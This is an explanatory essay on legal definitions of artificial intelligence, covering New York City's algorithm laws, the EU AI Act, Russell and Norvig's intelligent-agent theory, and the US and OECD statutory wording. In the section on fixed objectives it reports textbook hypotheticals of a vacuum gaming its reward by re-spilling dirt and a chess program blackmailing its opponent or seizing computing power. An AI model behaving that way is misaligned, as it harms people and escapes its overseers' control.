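# Defining artificial intelligence for regulation: intelligent agents or machine learning

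## What a legal definition of artificial intelligence has to do

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which computer systems count as AI under a statute or regulation. Duties to test, register or explain a system apply only to people whose systems meet the definition. Computer scientists have not agreed on a definition that drafters could copy. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, treats AI as the study of agents, meaning things that perceive their surroundings and act on them. In policy, the term often has a narrower meaning. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points out that policymakers often use "AI" to mean techniques that infer patterns from large sets of data, which researchers usually call machine learning.

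New York City faced this problem early. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill requiring city agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer residents who asked about the results of such systems. City officials doubted that the plan was feasible, and after negotiations the council dropped every disclosure requirement. The revised bill instead created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee its "automated decision systems". According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history of the episode from the AI Now Institute, the council passed the bill 47 to 0 that December. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force's members in May 2018.

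The statute, Local Law 49, defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use to make decisions or to help make them. Read literally, this definition covers most office software. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gives the example of a clerk who uses a spreadsheet formula to add up figures and looks at the total. The same definition also covered sophisticated predictive models. Some task force members wanted to keep the definition broad because a narrower one might exclude tools that deserved scrutiny. Others thought a broad definition would draw attention away from the systems the council had in mind and make any recommendation unworkable. Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of AI Now, argued that some spreadsheets should qualify, depending on their use. MuckRock's *With task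 force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, which reported Whittaker's criticism, gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors in a person's eligibility for benefits.

The group spent the autumn of 2018 and the following winter mainly on the definition. In April 2019 its chairs told the council that there was still no agreement, and in May members disagreed in public over a checklist meant to settle which tools qualified. The November report kept the statutory wording and proposed that the city sort its systems into levels of priority instead. The group also struggled because, for most of its term, it had no real systems to test the definition on.

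### Scope and definition

A law can limit what it covers in two places. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates the clause that sets the material scope, meaning the things or activities the law applies to ("this regulation applies to AI"), from the clause that defines the term ("AI means..."). A drafter can change either clause without changing the other. For example, a law may define AI very widely but apply only to AI that employers use in hiring.

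Local Law 49 had a structure of this kind, though the quarrel over spreadsheets partly obscured it. Alongside "automated decision system", the council defined a narrower term, "agency automated decision system", for systems that an agency uses in decisions on rules, policies or actions that affect the public. The recommendations it asked for all concerned the narrower term. A spreadsheet that totals the stationery budget meets the wide definition but arguably not the narrow one, while the benefits formula meets both. The narrower term did not solve the task force's problem, because the task force found it unclear even what counted as a "decision". But it suggests that members were relying on the wide definition to limit the law's scope when other provisions were meant to do so.

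The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, narrows its scope mostly through the rules that follow its definition. A system must first meet the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The Act's prohibitions, its rules for high-risk systems and its transparency rules then each apply to a smaller group. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. For example, an e-mail spam filter trained on labelled messages and software that ranks job applicants are both AI systems, but only the second falls under a listed high-risk use.

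In *EU*, a Conventus Law note on the guidelines, lawyers at the firm Linklaters call the Act "inch wide; mile deep". They consider the definition largely academic outside the heavily regulated uses, though they note that some limited transparency and literacy obligations also exist. This fairly describes who has compliance work to do, but it understates the risk of defining AI too narrowly. When a law regulates only a narrow list of uses, an overly broad definition does limited damage because the list excludes most systems. But later provisions cannot correct a definition that is too narrow, because a list of high-risk AI systems cannot cover a harmful system that the law doesn't count as AI.

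A legal definition can also apply before the duties that depend on it. The Act's definition has applied since February 2025, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation to July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for the duties as 2027 and 2028. A company may therefore have a high-risk AI system today but not owe the main duties until later.

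### Six requirements

Schuett draws on EU and US law and ordinary drafting practice to set out six requirements for a legal definition. Most of the examples below are Schuett's; the last comes from O'Shaughnessy.

| A definition should be | Meaning | Principle behind it | How a definition can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases the law has no reason to regulate | Proportionality | "Systems that achieve goals" takes in a program that plays games |
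| Not under-inclusive | It takes in the cases the law was meant to regulate | Effectiveness | The same words leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goal |
| Precise | One can tell clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | "Acts rationally" does not settle how often a system must choose the best action |
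| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine | "Intelligence" leads readers who know AI from films to imagine a human-like mind |
| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information that is usually at hand | Good legislative practice, which spares the courts | A court would have to run a Turing test, a trial of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation |
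| Flexible | It survives technical change | Good legislative practice, which spares the legislature | A list limited to "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" arguably omits systems that generate pictures |

These principles differ in legal force. Under the Treaty on European Union, EU action may go no further than its objectives require. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people must be able to find out unequivocally what their obligations are, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A rule that violates such principles can be void. A law that neglects practicability or flexibility is a bad law, but it is still valid. Effectiveness is harder to classify, and Schuett concedes that legal scholars dispute the concept.

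The requirements also conflict with one another. A list of named techniques is precise when enacted but may be out of date a few years later, while wording general enough to last tends to leave borderline cases unclear. Schuett's assessment of existing definitions of AI reflects this conflict. Schuett considers them flexible, since several are decades old and still usable, but imprecise and both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Whether they are understandable or practicable is debatable. Schuett admits that the scoring is subjective, and proposes that lawmakers not use the term AI in scope clauses at all.

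Schuett considers an objection from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that many legal terms are imprecise and courts manage. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is an especially vague term. Leaving the definition to judges would also only shift the problem to them. How much the vagueness matters probably depends on what the definition triggers. An agency unsure whether it must report a tool to city hall can report it and lose an hour, while a company unsure whether its product is illegal has a much stronger reason to complain.

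### Software, AI, machine learning and models

Software, the broadest term a drafter has to handle, means any instructions that a computer runs. Much software does only what a programmer spelled out. Examples include an ordinary spreadsheet and a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The European Commission calls such programs "basic data processing" and places them outside the AI Act.

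AI is a subset of software, and the boundary between it and other software is contested. The Commission recognises two families of AI technique. In the logic- and knowledge-based family, people encode facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. Early medical expert systems diagnosed patients from their symptoms this way. In machine learning, the program derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data or experience, and nobody writes that rule by hand. For example, the developers of a spam filter supply e-mails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the training procedure finds patterns that distinguish the two groups.

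Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks extract useful features from raw data, so engineers no longer have to pick the features by hand. The language models behind chatbots use deep learning. In ordinary technical usage, deep learning is one kind of machine learning, machine learning is one kind of AI, and AI is one kind of software.

A legal definition of artificial intelligence does not have to include all machine learning. The Commission accepts that a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures may technically count as machine learning, but it excludes such programs from the legal definition.

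An AI model is also different from an AI system. The model is the component that turns inputs into outputs, usually with parameters (adjustable numbers) fitted to data. The system is the whole product that developers build around one or more models or other AI techniques. In the spam filter, the model consists of the fitted numbers and the formula that uses them. The system also includes the mail program that feeds messages in and the folder where suspect ones land. Under recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

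Lawmakers have paid far more attention to systems than to models. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms against 43 for "AI model". For present-day neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture (how the network is put together), and treating everything else as part of the system.

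The distinction between a model and the system built on it helps determine who is responsible for a fault. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application that had produced obscene material. It placed the fault with them instead of the underlying model because components they had added had drawn the material out. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training set, and the service came back once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy changed the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. A law that covers only systems can have trouble reaching a defect in the model. The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

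### The choice, and the order of work

Every law on AI needs an operative category, which determines what a legal duty can apply to. Lawmakers must decide whether that category should be agents, learned systems, or something else, such as a particular use. Existing law gives no neutral starting point, because Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory and standards definitions to a few sources, chiefly Russell and Norvig's textbook and the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

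It helps to identify the harm before choosing a definition. Schuett borrows a question from the lawyer Jacob Turner: "why do we need to define AI at all?" Vacca's answer would have been that residents could not find out how an automated decision about them was made. That complaint hardly depends on the technique used. O'Shaughnessy recalls that in 2020 British officials derived school grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Their algorithm used statistical methods that were decades old, but it drew the same complaints about bias and secrecy as the newest systems. A category based on the effect of a decision suits this kind of harm. If the worry is instead that a driverless car will fail when it meets an object unlike anything in its training data, learned systems seem the natural category, because the danger comes from the learning.

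Once the drafter has named the harm and chosen the category, they can write the test, preferably as questions that the person who must comply can answer. New York City Council's second attempt, *Local Law No. 35* (2022), requires agencies to report each year on their "algorithmic tools". The city's technology office breaks the definition into three criteria, all of which a tool must meet: it uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or similar data analysis; it makes or assists decisions about policy; and those decisions materially affect the public. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), a hearing in October 2024 was told that some of these tools are not AI and some AI is not an algorithmic tool.

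The definition should next be tested on real borderline systems. Two members of the original task force, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that after almost a year the city had not identified a single system to them, and warned that a report based on hypothetical examples would be useless in practice. The task force eventually reviewed four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The systems that the definition excludes are also worth recording. The Brennan Center for Justice recommended to the task force that agencies publish the kinds of system they excluded, such as short-lived Excel formulas, with reasons that the public could challenge.

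Drafters then use the results to revise the wording. Local Law 35 excludes calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets by name, so it does not cover the clerk or the summation formula. Agencies can evidently work with this definition. New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) counts 86 tools reported by 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools for 2022. Those figures cannot show what the agencies left out, and on the most natural reading of the exclusion, they may leave out a spreadsheet used to decide who gets benefits.

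## What Russell and Norvig mean by an intelligent agent

Many legal definitions of AI draw on Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which defines the field in terms of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A percept is an input, such as a camera image or a typed command. More than 1,500 universities use the book, according to the catalogue entry from its publisher, Pearson.

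This definition does not mention learning. The book devotes one part, four of its 28 chapters, to machine learning. Later chapters on language, vision and robotics also draw on it, but much of the book covers search, logic and planning, where a program can work entirely from knowledge that people supplied. Russell and Norvig class machine learning as a subfield of AI and note that some AI systems do not use it.

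### The four approaches

Russell and Norvig sort earlier ideas of AI into four approaches, based on two questions. The first is whether researchers measure a machine against human beings or against an ideal standard called rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing. The second is whether they care about the machine's reasoning or its behaviour.

| | Human standard | Rational standard |
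|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly: reproduce the way people actually reason | Thinking rationally: draw correct conclusions by the laws of logic |
| Behaviour | Acting humanly: behave so much like a person that an observer cannot tell the difference | Acting rationally: do what leads to the best expected outcome |

In the previous edition, the *Introduction* chapter filled this grid with published definitions. It placed John Haugeland's 1985 phrase "machines with minds" under thinking humanly.

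Researchers who want machines to think like humans need evidence about human thought. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver around 1960, wanted more than correct solutions from their program, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of human subjects. The Turing test falls under acting humanly because it judges only the machine's answers. Russell and Norvig think AI researchers were right to spend little effort on passing it. They point out that engineers achieved flight after they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics.

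The "thinking rationally" approach is based on logic and goes back to Aristotle. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. But conventional logic requires knowledge that is certain, which people seldom have about politics or war. Probability theory makes it possible to reason under uncertainty, but correct reasoning alone does not make a machine act.

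Russell and Norvig prefer acting rationally for two reasons. First, it is more general than the logical approach, because correct inference is only one way of acting rationally. A person who pulls back from a hot stove by reflex does better than one who stops to deliberate. Some rational action therefore involves no inference, which matters when a law such as the EU AI Act makes a capability to infer the test of AI. Second, rationality has an exact mathematical definition. Researchers can work back from that definition to designs that provably satisfy it, which is largely impossible when the aim is to imitate people.

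### Percepts, actions and the agent function

In this theory, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent receives files, network packets and keystrokes, and acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. "Perceiving" here means receiving input and does not imply awareness. In practice, the environment is the part of the universe that affects the agent's inputs and that the agent's actions affect, though in principle it could be the whole universe.

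An agent's choice of action may depend on its built-in knowledge and on every percept so far, but not on anything it has not perceived. A complete description of its behaviour would therefore list an action for every possible history of percepts. Mathematically this is a function, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, writes as

f : P∗ → A

where P∗ is the set of all possible percept histories and A is the set of actions. Russell and Norvig illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Each percept consists of a location and the state of the floor there. The robot can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. It maps the history [A, Dirty] to "suck" and the history [A, Clean] to "right".

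The agent program, the software that produces the behaviour, is different from the agent function. In principle, a program could look up every action in an enormous table. Russell and Norvig calculate that the table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. They see the central task of AI as finding reasonably small programs that behave as well as the table would.

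The agent function describes only what an outsider could observe. A program written by hand and one produced by training have the same agent function if they respond identically to every history of percepts. A legal test can therefore distinguish them by how they were produced, but not by how they behave.

Russell and Norvig compare agents' behavior using a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. For the vacuum cleaner, this might be one point for each clean square at each moment. The measure comes from the designer or the users because, in Russell and Norvig's view, machines have no desires of their own.

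### Expected utility

A rational agent chooses the action that it can expect to score highest on the performance measure, given its percept history and built-in knowledge. The standard is expected performance because nobody could build an agent that always takes the action that turns out best. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man acts rationally when he crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls off an airliner overhead and kills him.

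When an agent is uncertain about the results of its actions, it can weigh them with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s. P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a, given what the agent knows, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

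Take a route planner that has to choose between two roads. The ring road always takes 30 minutes. The road through the centre takes 20 minutes with a probability of 80% and 60 minutes with a probability of 20%. If each minute of travel counts equally against a route, the planner compares 30 minutes with

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes

and recommends the centre. It will sometimes send a driver into an hour-long jam, and the recommendation will still have been rational. If an engineer typed in the probabilities, the planner has learned nothing. It is nonetheless an agent, and on the information it has, a rational one.

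The answer also depends on the utility function, even if the roads and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the driver has to catch a train in 40 minutes and cares about nothing else. If catching the train has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of 0, the ring road scores 1 and the centre scores 0.8, so the planner should recommend the ring road.

Russell and Norvig accept that perfect rationality, which means always taking the exactly optimal action, is infeasible in complex environments because it requires too much computation. They use it as a starting point for theory and also study limited rationality, which means acting appropriately when there isn't time for all the calculations one would like.

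### From reflex agents to learning agents

The textbook describes four basic kinds of agent program and then explains how to turn any of them into a learning agent. A simple reflex agent responds only to the current percept, using condition-action rules. An ordinary thermostat works this way. Its percept is the room temperature, and a typical rule is to switch the heating on if the temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. It doesn't record past temperatures or forecast future ones. Roli lists thermostats among agents, alongside humans and robots.

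Reflex rules fail when the current percept leaves out something that matters. Russell and Norvig use the example of an automated taxi that has to brake when the car in front brakes. A single video frame may not show whether two red lights are brake lights or ordinary tail lights. A model-based reflex agent still picks its actions by rule, but it also keeps an internal state, in this case the previous frame, so that it can detect both lights coming on together. To keep that state up to date, it needs a model of how the world changes and a model of how the state of the world affects its percepts.

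Which way the taxi should turn at a junction depends on its destination, so even complete knowledge of the road is not enough to decide. A goal-based agent also has a description of the situation it is meant to reach, and it works out which actions would lead there. Search and planning programs do this. Changing the taxi's destination means changing one goal, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules for every junction.

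Goals divide outcomes only into success and failure. Many routes reach the destination, but some are faster, safer or cheaper. A utility-based agent, such as the route planner, can trade speed against safety and weigh a likely success against a more valuable but less likely one.

None of these four designs has to learn. Engineers may write the rules, models, goals and utilities themselves. A learning agent adds machinery for improving them. The original agent becomes the performance element, the component that chooses actions. A learning element modifies that component using feedback from a critic, which compares results with a fixed performance standard. A problem generator suggests experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces. Passengers may leave no tip after a rough ride, and if the performance standard counts lost tips as a penalty, the taxi can learn to drive more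 gently.

Russell and Norvig say that engineers can build any type of agent with or without learning. The difference can be small. Suppose the route planner's developers let it estimate the probabilities from past journeys, and the road through the centre was slow on 30 of the last 100 trips. The expected time through the centre becomes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes, and the planner switches to the ring road. The formula is the same as before, and only the source of the two probabilities has changed. Under a definition limited to machine learning, this change could decide whether the product counts as AI.

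Russell and Norvig's definition does not require an agent to learn, but learning has become much more important in practice. They call it the preferred way to build the most advanced systems in many areas of AI, and they gave it more space in the 2021 edition because data, computing power and algorithms had improved.

### Autonomy as reliance on experience

Russell and Norvig do not require an agent to learn, but they expect a rational agent to learn as much as it can from its percepts. The exception is an environment that is completely known in advance and completely predictable, where the agent can act correctly without perceiving or learning anything. Such agents are fragile. For example, if someone takes away the ball of dung that a dung beetle is carrying to plug its nest, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging it. Evolution built into its behaviour the assumption that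 it would still have the ball, and the beetle cannot correct that assumption.

They call the quality the beetle lacks "autonomy". An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning processes. The words "and learning processes" are new in the fourth edition. The third edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, contrasted the designer's knowledge with the agent's percepts alone, though it also said that an autonomous agent should learn. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. A new agent needs some built-in knowledge, or it would have to act at random, but its behaviour can become independent of that knowledge as it gains experience.

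Lawyers are likely to read "autonomy" differently from Russell and Norvig. In the EU AI Act, it means some independence from human involvement. A thermostat may run for years without anyone touching it, but it has almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because its designer supplied the rule it follows. Software that constantly learns from new medical scans may have a lot, even if a doctor must approve everything it suggests. A drafter who copies "autonomous" from the textbook without its definition will probably end up with a different test from the textbook's.

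### Doubts about fixed objectives

Russell and Norvig call the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine acts to achieve it as well as possible. Control theory, statistics and economics have the same structure. A controller minimises a cost function, a statistical decision rule minimises a loss function, and an economic decision maker maximises utility.

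The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* argues that this model is probably wrong in the long run, because it assumes that people can state the objective completely. They can for chess or finding the shortest path, but it is harder for a self-driving car. If the car's only objective is safety, it should stay in the garage. For it to go anywhere, someone has to decide how much risk of injury is acceptable and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Even the vacuum cleaner, if rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects, may empty the dirt onto the floor and clean it up again.

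A mistaken objective has worse consequences when the machine is more capable. Russell and Norvig imagine a chess program that can reason and act beyond the board. To improve its chances of winning, it might blackmail its opponent or take over extra computing power. They see this behavior as a result of making victory the sole objective, not as a malfunction. Researchers can reset a faulty system and correct its objective in a laboratory, but that is not enough once the system is deployed.

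Russell and Norvig propose machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has reason to ask permission, learn from people's choices and defer to human control. One result in the book is that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. A route planner of this kind might ask whether the driver has a train to catch before assuming that every minute counts equally.

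The proposal is more a research programme than a description of the field. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all AI research so far has stayed within the standard model, and so has nearly all the technical material in their own book. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell predicts that the model will become "progressively untenable" in real applications. Elsewhere he treats the standard model as a special case of the new approach, for the unlikely event that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly.

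Earlier editions of Russell and Norvig's book described the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by human designers. In the 2021 preface, Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the system knows a fixed objective, and they say that it must learn what to maximise. Learning therefore has a larger role in the kind of AI they want people to build, but their definition of an agent still requires only percepts and actions.

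### Poole and Mackworth's alternative

In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) also define AI in terms of agents, but they tie the definition more closely to learning. They describe AI as the synthesis and analysis of computational agents that act intelligently. An agent acts intelligently if its actions suit its goals and circumstances, it adapts when these change, it learns from experience, and it chooses appropriately within the limits of what it can perceive and compute.

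Their idea of an agent is at least as broad as Russell and Norvig's. The opening section of their book, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, includes worms, thermostats, companies and countries among its examples. Another section, *Agents Situated in Environments*, explains that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it without representing them explicitly. The restriction comes from the word "intelligently", since an ordinary thermostat does not learn from experience, and neither does the route planner with typed-in probabilities.

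*Designing Agents* distinguishes the designer's knowledge from the agent's. It describes a factory robot that always paints the same car parts. Its designers may have put great effort into it, but the robot would not notice if a different part arrived. Russell and Norvig would say that it lacks autonomy. Poole and Mackworth treat the robot and a thermostat as highly specialised agents, at the opposite end of a range from flexible agents that can take on new tasks.

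This definition looks more promising for a law aimed at learned systems. However, Poole and Mackworth say that intelligence is a matter of degree, so it is unclear whether an agent that meets three of their four conditions is intelligent enough to count, and a court would have to decide.

### The definition as a legal test

Russell and Norvig define AI as a field of study, but rules on registering or marketing AI have to apply to systems. Schuett notes that some existing definitions of AI refer to disciplines and others to systems. A drafter has to turn "the study of agents" into something like "an AI system is an artificial agent", which makes a thermostat an AI system.

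In a narrower passage of the textbook, Russell and Norvig say that people expect computer agents to do more than ordinary programs: operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A statute that required all of this would exclude the thermostat and probably also an ordinary chess program, which pursues a goal that someone else gave it. The list describes what people hope for from agents, and some of the textbook's own reflex agents do not satisfy it.

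Russell and Norvig also warn against using the concept to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They intend it as a tool for analysing systems. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but this would tell us little about calculators. They say AI works at the end of the engineering spectrum where machines have significant computational resources and have to make nontrivial decisions. This is a sensible guide for choosing what to put in a textbook, but a law based on it would need to define "significant" and "nontrivial".

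Adding the word "rational" does not fix the problem. Besides the missing threshold, Schuett objects that in many cases nobody can determine in advance whether an action is the best in expectation. Rationality also depends on the performance measure. The vacuum cleaner's simple program is rational if it earns a point for each clean square at each moment. But it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean, so it is irrational if it also loses a point for each movement. A manufacturer could therefore change a product's legal status by changing the stated performance measure, without changing the product's code.

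Ordinary statistics raises the same problem of breadth. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, considers a program that runs a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, for example to estimate house prices from floor area. The data are the program's percepts, its goal is to find the estimate with the smallest error, and it adapts in the sense that more data can improve the fit. It therefore technically meets the criteria for an agent. This is consistent with Russell and Norvig, who themselves find their standard model in statistics.

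Dahlke suggests that whether an ordinary regression program counts as AI depends on the goal it is given. If the goal is to produce an estimate from a model that a person has specified, the program qualifies. If the goal is to develop its own model of the world, it does not, because it does not decide which variables to include or how to combine them. A neural network would pass this stricter test because it can learn concepts. But Dahlke concedes that the distinction is less clear for methods such as LASSO, a form of regression that also selects variables, and that deciding what counts as AI is often subjective in practice. Requiring a program to learn concepts would also turn the agent definition into one based on learning, which would exclude the hand-written route planner and many chess programs that the agent definition includes.

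A broad definition of an agent is a defect for a legislator, but it can help a researcher because one set of concepts then covers both simple and complicated machines, and a result about the simple ones may carry over. Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent* (2025) cites a survey from almost thirty years earlier whose sense-and-act definition included thermostats, bacteria and humans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Poole and Mackworth adopt an "all-encompassing view" that ranges from a thermostat to society. Russell and Norvig likewise want design principles that hold for agents in any imaginable environment.

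Counting a thermostat as an agent is harmless in a textbook and gives students an easy first example. If a statute includes it, the manufacturer may have to test, document or register it. If a legislature keeps the broad definition and adds a list of high-risk uses, it must depend almost entirely on that list to distinguish a thermostat from a system that decides who gets a loan.

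## How the agent definition became statutory wording

The agent definition entered law through two texts that later drafters copied. The US Congress enacted a list of five kinds of AI in 2018 for the Department of Defense. The OECD wrote a short description of an "AI system" in 2019 and revised it in 2023. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret AI laws, traces nearly all definitions in existing and proposed law to four families. Two of the families begin with the texts above. Of the other two, one starts from automated decisions and the other from general-purpose models.

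Congress chose these words to organise a department, and the OECD chose them for a non-binding recommendation, so neither was regulating companies. The handbook's editors found that drafters often reuse such definitions whole, with little awareness of the assumptions built into them.

### Section 238(g)

The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 became law on 13 August 2018. Section 238 provides for a senior official to oversee AI across the Department of Defense. Subsection (g) defines AI for that section in five paragraphs, and a system has to match only one of them.

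| Paragraph | What it covers | Nearest approach in Russell and Norvig |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Systems that work "under varying and unpredictable circumstances" without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience and improve with data | None of the four, though the second half describes a learning agent |
| (2) | Systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like" perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Acting humanly |
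| (3) | Systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks | Thinking humanly and acting humanly |
| (4) | Techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | One of the two thinking approaches, but it is unclear which |
| (5) | Systems "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals | Acting rationally |

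Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the Act, traces paragraph (5) to Russell and Norvig's rational agent. The Act matches the other approaches in their classification of AI less closely. Paragraph (3) merges two of them, and no paragraph plainly describes thinking rationally, the approach based on logic.

Russell and Norvig choose between the four approaches, but Congress accepted all four as alternatives and added machine learning. The route planner with typed-in probabilities falls under paragraph (5) because its engineers designed it to pick the route with the best expected result. A spam filter that improves with labelled e-mails falls under paragraph (1), whether or not anyone considers it an agent. Congress therefore did not have to choose between agents and learned systems. The list of five kinds may not be complete, since the Act provides that AI "includes" them, while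 a stricter definition would use "means".

Much of this wording had appeared in an earlier bill, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017. *Everything Is Not Terminator: America's First AI Legislation* reprints the bill's definition. The bill covered "systems that act rationally", while the 2018 Act covers systems "designed to" act rationally. Schuett objects that nobody can tell in advance whether an action is the best in expectation. The change partly answers this objection, because a court can look at what the designers were trying to build. Congress also added the reference to data sets in paragraph (1) and dropped a sliding scale that treated more human-like systems as using more AI.

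Dalton thinks the breadth of section 238(g) helps a department that plans over decades and has to coordinate hand-written logic, statistical models and robots. But that breadth also makes "AI washing" easier, where an office relabels ordinary automation as AI to win funding. Paragraph (4) could arguably cover basic statistical models, and the Act does not define how much oversight is "significant". These faults do little harm when the definition only determines which official oversees a project. They matter more in a law that imposes duties and fines, so Dalton considers reusing the definition in regulation a problem.

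Legal commentators disagreed early on about whether the textbook was a good source. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018), a blog post from Harvard Law School, rejects all four of the textbook's approaches as legal definitions because acting humanly is too broad and the other three are too narrow. It suggests that legislators consider algorithmic decision-making or machine learning instead. Stanford Law School's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends percepts and actions as the right foundation, from which lawyers can derive definitions of particular types of AI. "Acting rationally" is narrow if it means always choosing the best action, which hardly any real machine does, but it covers a great many machines, even thermostats, if it only means aiming at a goal.

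### The OECD definition and the US Code

The OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted on 22 May 2019, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for "a given set of human-defined objectives", produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". These systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, recommend the 2019 definition to policymakers, partly because it "meshes well" with Russell and Norvig's. They read it as describing a system that takes input from an environment and pursues a goal by producing a decision or other output. That reading adds input, which the 2019 definition does not mention. The definition includes objectives, outputs and an environment, but not the agent's perception of that environment.

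Congress included a definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), repeats the OECD definition's wording on objectives, outputs and environments almost word for word but leaves out autonomy. A second sentence adds that AI systems use "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

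The added sentence could decide which systems count as AI. A route planner that estimates its probabilities from past journeys abstracts its inputs into a model, but one whose engineers typed in the probabilities does not, because they did the abstraction beforehand. If a court treated the sentence as a requirement, section 9401(3) would come close to a machine-learning definition. If the court treated it as a description of how AI usually works, both planners would qualify. The wording slightly favours the broader reading, since "means" appears only in the first sentence.

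Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the 2020 Act, considers the Act's definition an improvement on section 238(g) because it drops the comparisons with human beings and names no technique. According to Adams and colleagues, many executive orders on AI from both the Biden and Trump administrations use the Act's definition. Slides for a Colorado General Assembly task force describe the definition in the October 2023 order as one that "looks awfully familiar by now".

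### The 2023 revision

The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, after ChatGPT and image generators had prompted lawmakers to check whether their definitions covered such systems. Some accounts date the change to 2024, when the OECD amended the recommendation again.

The revised definition adds "content" to the list of outputs, so that it covers programs that write text or draw pictures. It also adds input, which the earlier definition left out, by describing a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" and may be "explicit or implicit". The OECD also notes that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment" as well as in their autonomy.

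Christine Custis, another handbook author, suggests a reason for dropping "human-defined". People may write only general principles and leave the rest to machines, as Anthropic did when it used AI models guided by written rules to help train another model.

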